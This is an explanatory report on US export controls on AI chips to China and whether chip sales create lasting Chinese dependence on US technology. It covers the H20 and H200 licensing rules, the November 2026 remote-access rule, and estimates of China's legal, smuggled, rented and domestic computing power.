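# Does Buying US AI Chips Make China Lastingly Dependent on US Technology?

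## The chips, the US rules and the buyers

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips. For most of that time Chinese firms could still buy some US AI chips, usually weakened versions, and in December 2025 President Donald Trump decided to let them buy a much more powerful one, the Nvidia H200.

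In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) summarised the administration's hope that Nvidia would draw customers away from Chinese chipmakers and so deprive them of the revenue and feedback they need to improve. But he noted that China wanted a domestic supply chain long before the US controls, and that its government had signalled it would use foreign chips only for what Chinese companies could not yet make. The two sides disagree about whether the purchases create lasting dependence.

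### What an AI chip does

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To turn a question into an answer, a computer multiplies the input by these weights and adds up the results, layer after layer. The multiplications are simple and largely independent, so a chip that does thousands of them at once is much faster than an ordinary processor. Stacks of memory chips beside the AI processor, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hold the weights and feed them to it.

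Training is the search for good weights. The model predicts a piece of text, the software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and this repeats over trillions of words. The largest runs use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the speed of the links between chips matters too because they must keep exchanging results. Inference is running the finished model for users. Developers also use a lot of computing power for experiments. According to Phillips-Robins, OpenAI used most of its 2024 supply for research rather than for training or serving its public models.

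How fast a chip does all this work depends on both its arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from its memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes and perform about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so the reading takes about 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that time.

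Operators reduce the waste by serving many users together, so that one pass through the memory can produce a token for each of them. In this example, the H200's arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at roughly 200 simultaneous users. This estimate leaves out the memory that each conversation uses, which makes bandwidth more of a constraint. Training and reading a long prompt are similar to serving many users, because the chip processes many tokens at once. Bandwidth matters most when a chip writes long answers for a few users at a time.

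### The H100-equivalent

Analysts usually add up a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak arithmetic speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The older A100 performs 312 trillion, or about 0.32 H100e, so a thousand A100s count as about 320 H100e.

US regulations use a closely related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so dividing any TPP figure by 15,800 converts it to H100e.

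The H100e unit leaves out memory, so it can understate a chip's performance, as it does for the H20 under light loads. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay within the US limits of 2023. It performs 148 trillion operations a second, about 15% of the H200's figure, and so counts as 0.15 H100e. But it reads memory at 4.0 terabytes a second, which is faster than the H100 and five-sixths as fast as the H200. When running the 70-billion-weight model for a single user, an H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds a token and an H200 needs 14.6, so the H20 is about 83% as fast. This advantage disappears under a heavy load, because the H20 reaches the limit of its computing speed at fewer than 40 users. Its maximum output is 15% of a fully loaded H200's.

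So an H20 is worth between 0.15 and 0.83 of an H200 for inference, depending on the load, and about 0.15 for training. Any estimate of China's computing power in H100e will undervalue a stock with many H20s if their owners use them mainly for inference. The H200 also scores the same 1.0 as the H100 despite having over 40% more memory bandwidth, and a chip with slow links to other chips does not score lower. H100e also measures peak speed, which real programs do not reach, and how close they get depends partly on software.

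### The buyers

Most of the demand comes from China's platform companies, its largest technology firms. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and runs the Doubao chatbot. Alibaba began in online retail and now has a large cloud business and the Qwen family of models. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, publishes games and rents out computing power. Baidu, best known for its search engine, develops the Ernie models and designs its own AI chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, are much smaller and concentrate on developing models. Phillips-Robins wrote that Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly pressing their government for access to the H200 within days of Trump's decision. The main domestic alternative to US chips is the Ascend series from Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker.

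### Which chips China could buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first chip rule on 7 October 2022 and revised it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Under these rules, anyone selling advanced chips to China needs a licence, and for years BIS's default was to refuse it.

The first rule covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic speed but had slower links. The 2023 revision dropped the test of link speed and limited arithmetic speed, which barred both chips. Nvidia then made the H20, which cut arithmetic speed but kept the memory. The government blocked the H20 too in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher (2025) recounted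 in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

| Nvidia chip | When US rules allowed its sale to China | H100e | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | Until October 2022 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| H800 | Early 2023 to October 2023 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025, and again from July 2025 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| H200 | From 15 January 2026 (announced in December 2025), by licence and with a 25% payment to the US government | 1.0 | 4.8 |

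The H100e figures are based on Nvidia's published 16-bit speeds, and the A100 and A800 bandwidths are for the versions with 80 gigabytes of memory. The H200 is six to seven times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic, but it is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. Blackwell, whose B200 chip comes to about 2.3 H100e, has never been legally on sale in China.

Trump's December announcement became law through a BIS rule of 15 January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It replaced the presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP (about 1.3 H100e) and below 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The H200 passes easily. The MI325X, from Nvidia's American rival AMD, only just fits under the arithmetic limit. The seller must also meet several conditions:

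- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- A laboratory with its headquarters in the United States, and no ties to the parties, must test samples there before export.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, among them Russia and Iran.

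The 25% payment depends on the route the chips take. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips went through the United States so that the government could collect the payment as a tariff. That fits the January rule, which relaxed the policy only for exports from the United States and kept the presumption of refusal for chips sent from anywhere else. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so without that restriction they would have had no reason to pass through the United States.

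A licence thus permits sales to a particular buyer, and officials can cap or withdraw it. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers held H200 licences by July 2026, but deliveries were still negligible amid scrutiny from both governments. The approvals were large, as Reuters reported in *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

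### Renting abroad and the rule of 16 November 2026

A Chinese company could also use chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and sending its programs there over the internet. This remote access was legal because BIS had given an advisory opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud did not fall under the export regulations. BIS confirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

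As a result, a seller needed a licence to supply controlled chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary for its own data centre abroad. BIS had required this since November 2023 and repeated the requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, which *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes. But nobody needed a licence if the subsidiary rented the same chips from a Malaysian or Singaporean operator. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied Chinese firms with computing power in this way from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips into China, which the company denies.

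On 16 November 2026 BIS extended its export controls with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule is not a ban, because BIS will decide on licences case by case.

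"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or H200s, or roughly 330 B200s. The largest models take tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to train, so the threshold covers clusters far smaller than a leading developer would want. An operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer over several sites, because data centres that share work through a network count together, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a data centre whose chips were bought for another purpose later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must then obtain a licence, even if they had no part in the original export.

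Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's start on 19 November, to get a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thought some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements were open to dispute. Since the deadline falls after December 2026, nobody can yet tell how much rented capacity Chinese firms will lose.

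The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which product or video to show next. This may matter a good deal to platform companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, because ranking videos and goods is central to their business. They can keep renting US chips abroad for that work, but training a language model on those chips falls under the new control.

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company can therefore still equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but the limit on serving Chinese customers has no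 such exemption and applies there too. BIS added that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

Another part of the rule covers chips that Chinese companies design and have made by foreign foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs). BIS already required foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer was a controlled data-centre chip, unless they could show otherwise in one of several ways. The November rule removes some of those ways, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. This will make it harder for a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea to take a Chinese designer's order without a US licence. The change matters for dependence because it restricts one of the ways a Chinese firm could replace an Nvidia chip with its own.

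The rule calls the controlled products "super intelligence" chips because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence". It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the terms. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the terms to the Treasury and the National Security Council, not to the bureau.

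### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November, a day after the rule appeared, Nvidia's interim chief executive Colette Kress told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". The Hopper generation includes the H100, the H200 and the H20. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and left any further sales out of its forecast, Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

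The timing suggests that Nvidia stopped the sales for political reasons, though that is an inference. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and the chief advocate of the China sales, had resigned the week before amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Kress had replaced him. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's newly appointed chair, came closest to explaining the decision when he said national security dynamics "are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The January licensing policy remained in place, but Nvidia stopped using it. AMD could still apply for its own licences.

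By 9 December Huang was chief executive again, and Congress was close to putting part of the policy into law. The House had included three export-control bills in its final version of the annual defence bill, The Business Times reported in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act aims to track chips after export, and the Match Act aims to bring allies such as the Netherlands and Japan into line on chipmaking equipment. Blackwell is a generation ahead of the H200, which Washington still allowed into China case by case at the time of *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The ban would therefore leave the H200 legal to sell with a licence, but it was still unclear whether Nvidia would resume shipping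 it under Huang.

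## What lasting dependence would mean and how to test for it

When Nvidia stopped shipping chips to China in November 2026, its customers there lost future deliveries, but the chips they already had kept running. People in this debate use "dependence" to mean reliance on chips already delivered, on future deliveries, on Nvidia's software, or on the foreign factories used to produce China's own chips. A ban on sales affects each of these differently.

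### Four kinds of dependence

A Chinese company that owns US chips relies on them every day, but Washington has little power over those chips. After Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about security risks, the company insisted in 2025 that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and back doors", as Gordon reported in *U.S.-China chip war* (2025). The Chinese company's reliance shrinks over the years as its chips fail and newer ones do the same work more cheaply.

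Losing access to new US chips would mostly slow a company's growth in computing power. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100e and plans to add 50,000 over the next year, all from Nvidia. If the United States stops sales on the first day, the company keeps its 100,000 but ends the year a third below the 150,000 it planned. If Chinese chipmakers can supply 25,000 of the missing units, it ends the year only a sixth below. The harm from a ban therefore depends on how long it lasts and how much the domestic industry can make.

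The company also relies on Nvidia's software, chiefly CUDA, which programs use to run on Nvidia's chips, and on engineers who know how to use it. This reliance could keep the company buying from Nvidia even after a good Chinese chip goes on sale, because it would have to rewrite and retest its programs before switching.

China's own chips rely on foreign manufacturing. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly made nearly three million dies (the pieces of silicon inside finished chips) for Huawei's Ascend line in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. This reliance gives the United States and its allies power over China, which they exercise through controls on foundries, memory and chipmaking machines. Selling H200s does not create this reliance, so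 it should not be counted as a benefit of the sales. If Chinese companies gave up Nvidia for Huawei, they would rely even more on foreign manufacturing for Chinese chips.

### When dependence lasts

China's dependence on US chips is lasting if Chinese companies would keep buying them even when they could get as many adequate Chinese chips as they needed. The usual reason would be lock-in, where past purchases make it costly to switch suppliers. Chinese companies may instead be bridging, which means buying US chips only until domestic supply is sufficient. They still depend on US chips in the meantime, but that dependence is temporary.

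A small calculation shows what lock-in requires. Say a company needs a quantity Q of computing power each year, and a unit costs u on US chips and c on Chinese chips, counting electricity and maintenance. Leaving Nvidia costs a one-off sum S for rewriting software, training engineers and lost time. Over T years, the company gains by leaving if

(u − c) × Q × T > S.

A company that spends $1 billion a year on US chips and could do the same work on Chinese chips for 10% less would save $100 million a year by switching. If the switch cost $250 million, it would pay for itself in two and a half years. The company is locked in if the switching cost S is so large that it stays with Nvidia even though Chinese chips are cheaper. This calculation doesn't apply in a shortage, because the Chinese chips aren't available to buy.

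The saving from switching grows with the number of chips a company uses, while much of the cost of rewriting a program is the same for a thousand chips as for a hundred thousand. The largest buyers should therefore be the hardest to lock in. The risk of losing supply also belongs in u. If a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance each year of a ban that would cost it $500 million, that risk adds $100 million a year to the expected cost of relying on US chips. Each time Washington closes the market, Chinese buyers have reason to raise their estimate of the chance of another ban.

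The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a country has influence over a trading partner if it can interrupt their trade, the partner would lose a lot, and the partner could not easily replace the trade. He drew on Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe. The influence also depends on which side would suffer more. China supplies around 90% of the world's rare earths, the metals that go into many magnets and electronic parts, and when it suspended exports in 2025 it halted factories in the United States and Europe. According to Gordon, American officials then defended relaxing several export controls as necessary to get rare earth magnets again. So the United States can be dependent too, and China might answer a threat to stop selling chips by threatening to stop selling magnets.

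*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extended this line of thought from pairs of countries to networks. Some networks have hubs that nearly everyone must use, such as the system banks use to send each other payment messages. A state that has suitable domestic institutions and legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the paper calls this the "panopticon effect") or cut a rival off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The paper found that the United States could watch internet traffic but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other countries be shut out of the network.

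Selling chips fits this model poorly. Once an H200 is in a data centre in China, the computing done on it doesn't pass through an American hub. A Chinese company that rents the same chip from an American cloud provider does depend on a hub, because the provider can record the company's activity and end the contract.

### The case for selling

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave the best-known version of the argument in July 2025, when the government let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again. He wanted sales large enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software built around them. He also said the United States would "keep one step ahead of what they can build" so that China kept buying, according to Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*.

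White House officials applied the same reasoning to the much stronger H200. They planned to keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the best available chips, as Albergotti reported in *The biggest fear in the AI race* (2025). The buyers would then build their technology around CUDA and put less effort into replacing it.

*Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China*, an article in the Taipei newsletter Culpium, gives one of the fullest defences of the sales, although its writer opposes them. It argues that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are private companies competing with one another, so each will buy Nvidia's chips if it can, to avoid falling behind. If none of them can, they all make do with Huawei's chips and none loses ground to the others. Huawei then spends the revenue on research and factories, and its chips improve. On this argument, sales to China would take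 that revenue away from Huawei while Chinese AI companies built their systems on CUDA, which Washington could later threaten to withdraw.

This defence combines two effects. CUDA would make it hard for Chinese customers to leave Nvidia, and lost revenue would delay Chinese chipmakers in developing a good alternative. A long enough delay would give Washington much of what it wants from lock-in, even if CUDA did little to keep customers from switching.

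Jensen Huang focuses more on what happens without sales. He told investors in 2025 that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from US competition only strengthens them abroad". In remarks prepared for Congress in December 2026, he argued that a complete ban would push China to expand its own industry and give Huawei an opportunity, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia has a financial interest in these sales, since Huang had valued China's AI market at $50 billion. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written for a Senate hearing on 3 December, he also stated a wider aim, that the whole world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology.

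Gordon reported that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, also did not want Chinese technology to become the standard or Huawei to build a "digital Belt and Road" in other countries. The phrase refers to China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Keeping Huawei out of third countries is a separate goal from keeping Chinese buyers dependent. Sales to China might help the first goal by slowing Huawei down, or hurt it by leaving Huawei with more chips to export.

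Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, defended the H200 decision without arguing that China would become addicted to American chips. For decades, he wrote, the United States had used a "sliding scale", selling technology somewhat behind its best so that other countries had less reason to develop alternatives. He thought the controls in force before December 2025 had failed to stop Huawei from building systems that could train language models, and had given everyone in China a reason to get rid of "the point of leverage that we can't even wield properly", as Albergotti quoted him. His argument requires only a modest effect on Chinese incentives, but it still assumes that companies and officials in China would work less hard on their own chips if they could buy American ones.

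### The case against

In September 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, replied to Lutnick in *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, which compared AI chips to generators. An electricity company can raise its prices or cut off a customer at any time, but a generator's manufacturer has no control over it after the sale. The owner can run it for years, use it alongside other sources of power and eventually replace it with another make. Similarly, a Chinese developer can run its own software on Nvidia chips, use Chinese chips alongside them and gradually switch to the Chinese ones.

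The comparison works well for chips already in China but less well for a company that needs more computing power every year, because owning one generator does not help a company get the next. CNAS answered that China would soon have other sources of chips. It pointed to Anthropic, which had moved most of its computing from Nvidia to chips designed by Amazon and Google, and to Google DeepMind, which trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips. CNAS reasoned that if American companies could leave Nvidia without any political pressure, Chinese companies with strong national incentives probably could too.

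Those examples are good evidence that a well-staffed company can switch away from CUDA, but weaker evidence that Chinese companies can, because Anthropic and Google had plenty of excellent chips to switch to. A Chinese company may have to switch to a slower chip that is also hard to get.

Other opponents expect the Chinese government to end any dependence on US chips. Jeff Smith and Bryan Burack of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described bridging in the Washington Examiner's *Supercharging China's AI capabilities would be a mistake* (2025). They wrote that Chinese companies want as many American chips as possible until Huawei catches up, and will then discard Nvidia. They noted that China had spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014, and that Xi Jinping had called in 2020 for a supply system that China controlled itself. In 25 years of covering the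 subject, the writer at Culpium had not seen a foreign company establish an unassailable position in China. He also thought a ban could hardly spur a programme that had begun long before it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same case in January 2026. AsiaOne quoted him as writing that China would develop its own chips "one way or another", and that until then American sales were "giving them a big boost". He too has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies.

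McGuire disputed that Huawei was a serious rival. He calculated that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, far above most forecasts, its output would equal about 4% of Nvidia's computing power. Three million H200s sold to China that year would provide more computing power than China could otherwise make for itself until 2028 or 2029. He concluded that the sales would remove a shortage that was holding back Chinese AI. But if he is right about Huawei, Chinese companies will want US chips for years, and it will be a long time before they discard Nvidia as the Heritage authors expect. Opponents of the sales therefore disagree about how long China would rely on US chips.

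Both sides also cite China's own import restrictions as evidence. Albergotti reported that White House officials took signs that Beijing might limit H200 purchases as proof that it feared for its chipmakers. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. According to the Heritage paper, Beijing was shutting out chips it wanted to replace with domestic ones, while remaining open to those China could not yet match.

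Later events count somewhat against the theory that Beijing was negotiating. Washington offered a better chip, but Nvidia told regulators in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales of it, AsiaOne reported. Beijing could have been holding out for Blackwell. More probably, it worried that imports would weaken China's chipmakers. In that case, the White House was right about the effect of sales, but Beijing can prevent that effect by limiting imports.

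### What each side concedes

Lutnick said in the same interview that China was "more than capable of building their own" chips, so he was not claiming that it had no alternative to American ones. Huang accepts that national security requires some limits on sales and that American customers should get the most advanced chips first. Albergotti thought the H200 decision would not be a catastrophe even if it failed, but he wrote that few people believed American technology would ever become the standard in China.

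CNAS granted that the lock-in argument had "some merit", because engineers who build on CUDA develop skills and programs suited to it, but called the cost of switching significant but surmountable. Heritage agreed that banning sales would not send Chinese companies to a domestic competitor for now, because it thought no such competitor could yet meet the demand.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, criticized the H20 deal, but in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) he accepted that selling chips could prolong Chinese reliance on American hardware. He proposed selling only chips slightly better than the best that China could make in commercial quantities, and capping China's total computing power at 10% of America's. The total would include Chinese-made chips, so growth in Huawei's output would leave less room for American sales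 unless America's computing power grew as fast. The cap would therefore tend to reduce China's reliance over time, even though Moolenaar hoped to extend it.

He also wanted to let Chinese customers rent chips of the same standard from American cloud companies, which could check customers' identities and record each job. CNAS likewise favoured renting in the full version of its article, published by Just Security. Renting gives the United States the most continuing control, because a cloud company can cut off a customer, whereas a chip keeps working after it is sold. But the rule of November 2026 now restricts large-scale renting by requiring licences.

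### Four tests

Nearly everyone agrees that Chinese companies rely on US chips now, so more evidence of that will not settle whether the reliance will last. As long as Chinese chips cannot fill the whole market, the most useful evidence comes from cases where a buyer can already get a Chinese chip that is good enough for the work.

| Test | What lock-in would look like | What bridging would look like |
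| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of present capacity | The US share of new purchases stays high as Chinese chips become available | The US share of new purchases falls as Chinese output rises |
| Replaceability | Buyers keep using US chips for work that available Chinese chips can do | Buyers move each kind of work once a Chinese chip can do it |
| Displacement | Imports leave Chinese chips unsold | Chinese chipmakers sell all they can make, with or without imports |
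| Response to a cut in supply | Buyers return to US chips for all their work when sales resume | Buyers return only for the work that Chinese chips cannot do |

The share of present capacity is the portion of Chinese companies' computing power, at home and rented abroad, that comes from US chips. It measures how much they have at stake. High demand for Nvidia chips does not prove lock-in, because a company that planned to leave Nvidia in three years would still try to buy H200s today. Treating that demand as proof is the most common mistake people make in judging dependence.

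The trend in the US share of new purchases is more informative than the US share of all the chips China owns, because the latter changes slowly. Suppose Chinese companies own 1,000,000 H100e, 80% of it American, and add 500,000 in a year, 20% of it American and the rest Chinese. The US share of the total is still 60%. Smuggling makes both figures uncertain, because a count of licensed sales would miss restricted chips that reach China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up there.

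How easily a Chinese chip can replace a US one depends on whether it can do the particular job, whether the buyer can get enough of them, and what it costs to move the software. People often compare only the best chip on each side, which leaves out quantity. Problems blamed on CUDA may also have other causes. The Washington Examiner reported that when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025, the complaints were about unstable hardware, slow links between chips and inferior software. Better hardware would solve the first two, and only the software complaint has much to do with lock-in. It would be good evidence of lock-in if a company had enough suitable Chinese chips for a job but kept ordering Nvidia's for it at a similar or higher price.

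Displacement is the number of Chinese chips left unsold for each US chip imported. Measuring it tests the claim that US chip sales deprive Huawei of revenue and users. McGuire cited a DeepSeek finding that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so an H200 that fully replaced 910Cs would leave about 1.7 of them unsold. If Huawei already had more orders than it could fill, displacement would be zero, because another customer would take the chips. Unsold stock, price cuts or idle production lines after imports arrived would be evidence of a loss to Huawei.

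Washington has closed and reopened the market several times, so the way Chinese companies respond to a cut in supply is the closest thing to an experiment. A company that keeps releasing models after a cut may still be relying on stockpiled, smuggled or rented chips. A rush to buy when sales resume doesn't prove lock-in either, since any buyer that expects another ban will stock up. A better test is what happens to work that the company moved to Chinese chips during the cut. A locked-in company would move it back to Nvidia, while one that had used Nvidia only as a bridge would leave it where it was. If Beijing ordered the move, the result would be weak evidence of how much it cost to leave Nvidia, but the dependence would still have ended.

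The cut that began in November 2026 will be a harder test than earlier cuts, which left Chinese companies free to rent US chips abroad. Nanos and colleagues noted that Nvidia has reportedly also told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

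## How much of China's computing power comes from US chips

US-designed chips provide about half of the AI computing power inside China. Including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad raises the US share to roughly two-thirds. These figures are for about the end of 2025, and they are rough because nobody publishes how many chips Chinese companies smuggle or rent. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips overseas.

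### Where the chips come from

The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated the computing power from each of four sources and added up the estimates.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
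| US chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| US chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the most reliable part of the count, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales. Chinese buyers acquired about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. The H20s amount to 224,000 H100e, nearly half of the legal total. The A100 figure is the least certain, since Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and Zakaria had to estimate how many went to China. The AMD figure looks too high. ChinaTalk counts 32,500 MI308X chips as 21,500 H100e, or 0.66 each, but describes the chip as AMD's equivalent of the H20, which it counts as 0.15. Correcting this would lower the legal total by less than 4%. The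 count excludes the H200 because orders for it were still unconfirmed.

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is second. It had sold about 470,000 chips, but they add only 70,500 H100e because each is much slower than an H100. Eight smaller makers together contribute about 133,000 H100e. Some of their sales figures stop in mid-2025, and the conversion to H100e relies on the makers' advertised speeds. Zakaria doubted that the chips always reach those speeds.

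For smuggled chips, Zakaria started from a CNAS estimate of 140,000 for 2024 and counted each one as a full H100. For 2025, he ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which gave 312,000 H100e. In this method, the analyst sets a plausible range for each unknown quantity, has a computer draw values from those ranges many thousands of times, and looks at the spread of the totals. A single piece of news can change the result a lot. Zakaria's figure for 2025 had been 240,000 until US prosecutors brought a case over $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

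Zakaria used another simulation for rented chips. It combined ranges for known data centres in Southeast Asia, the largest of them an Oracle site in Malaysia that serves ByteDance, with ranges for American, European and other Asian providers. He then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. Nobody can check that multiplier against sales records or customs forms. Zakaria asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their capacity served Chinese customers, and none told him.

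The range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, matches the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. If the errors were independent, all four estimates would rarely be at their low ends together, so the true 90% range would be narrower. But some of the errors are probably linked. For example, if Nvidia chips counted as rented in a Malaysian data centre are actually in China, they should have been counted as smuggled. That mistake would not change the total, but it would change the US share of the chips inside China.

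### Other estimates of smuggling and renting

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, data and money behind AI, gives a higher estimate of smuggling. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a central estimate of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the quantity in two ways. First, it added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100e, and adjusted the total for false reports and undetected cases to get 530,000. Second, it used reporting on sellers inside China to estimate the size of the market there, which gave 700,000. The largest unknown in the first method is the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

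The two groups disagree less about the number of chips than about their type. Epoch AI puts its own estimate at 466,000 chips and ChinaTalk's at 378,000. But Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100. ChinaTalk probably overstated the computing power for 2024, because about a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were older A100s. Epoch AI converts the CNAS figure for that year to 103,000 H100e, not 140,000.

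About 111,000 H100e of the documented total comes from 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, the Singapore rental company. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips but gave no number (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). If Nvidia is right, the documented total falls to about 170,000 H100e, and many of the 50,000 chips may belong in the count of rented chips instead.

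Trade statistics provide a partial check on Epoch AI's central estimate. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the largest case on Epoch AI's list, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of the estimate, and it covers only trade with Malaysia. Some of the gap may not come from smuggling, because countries record the origin of goods differently.

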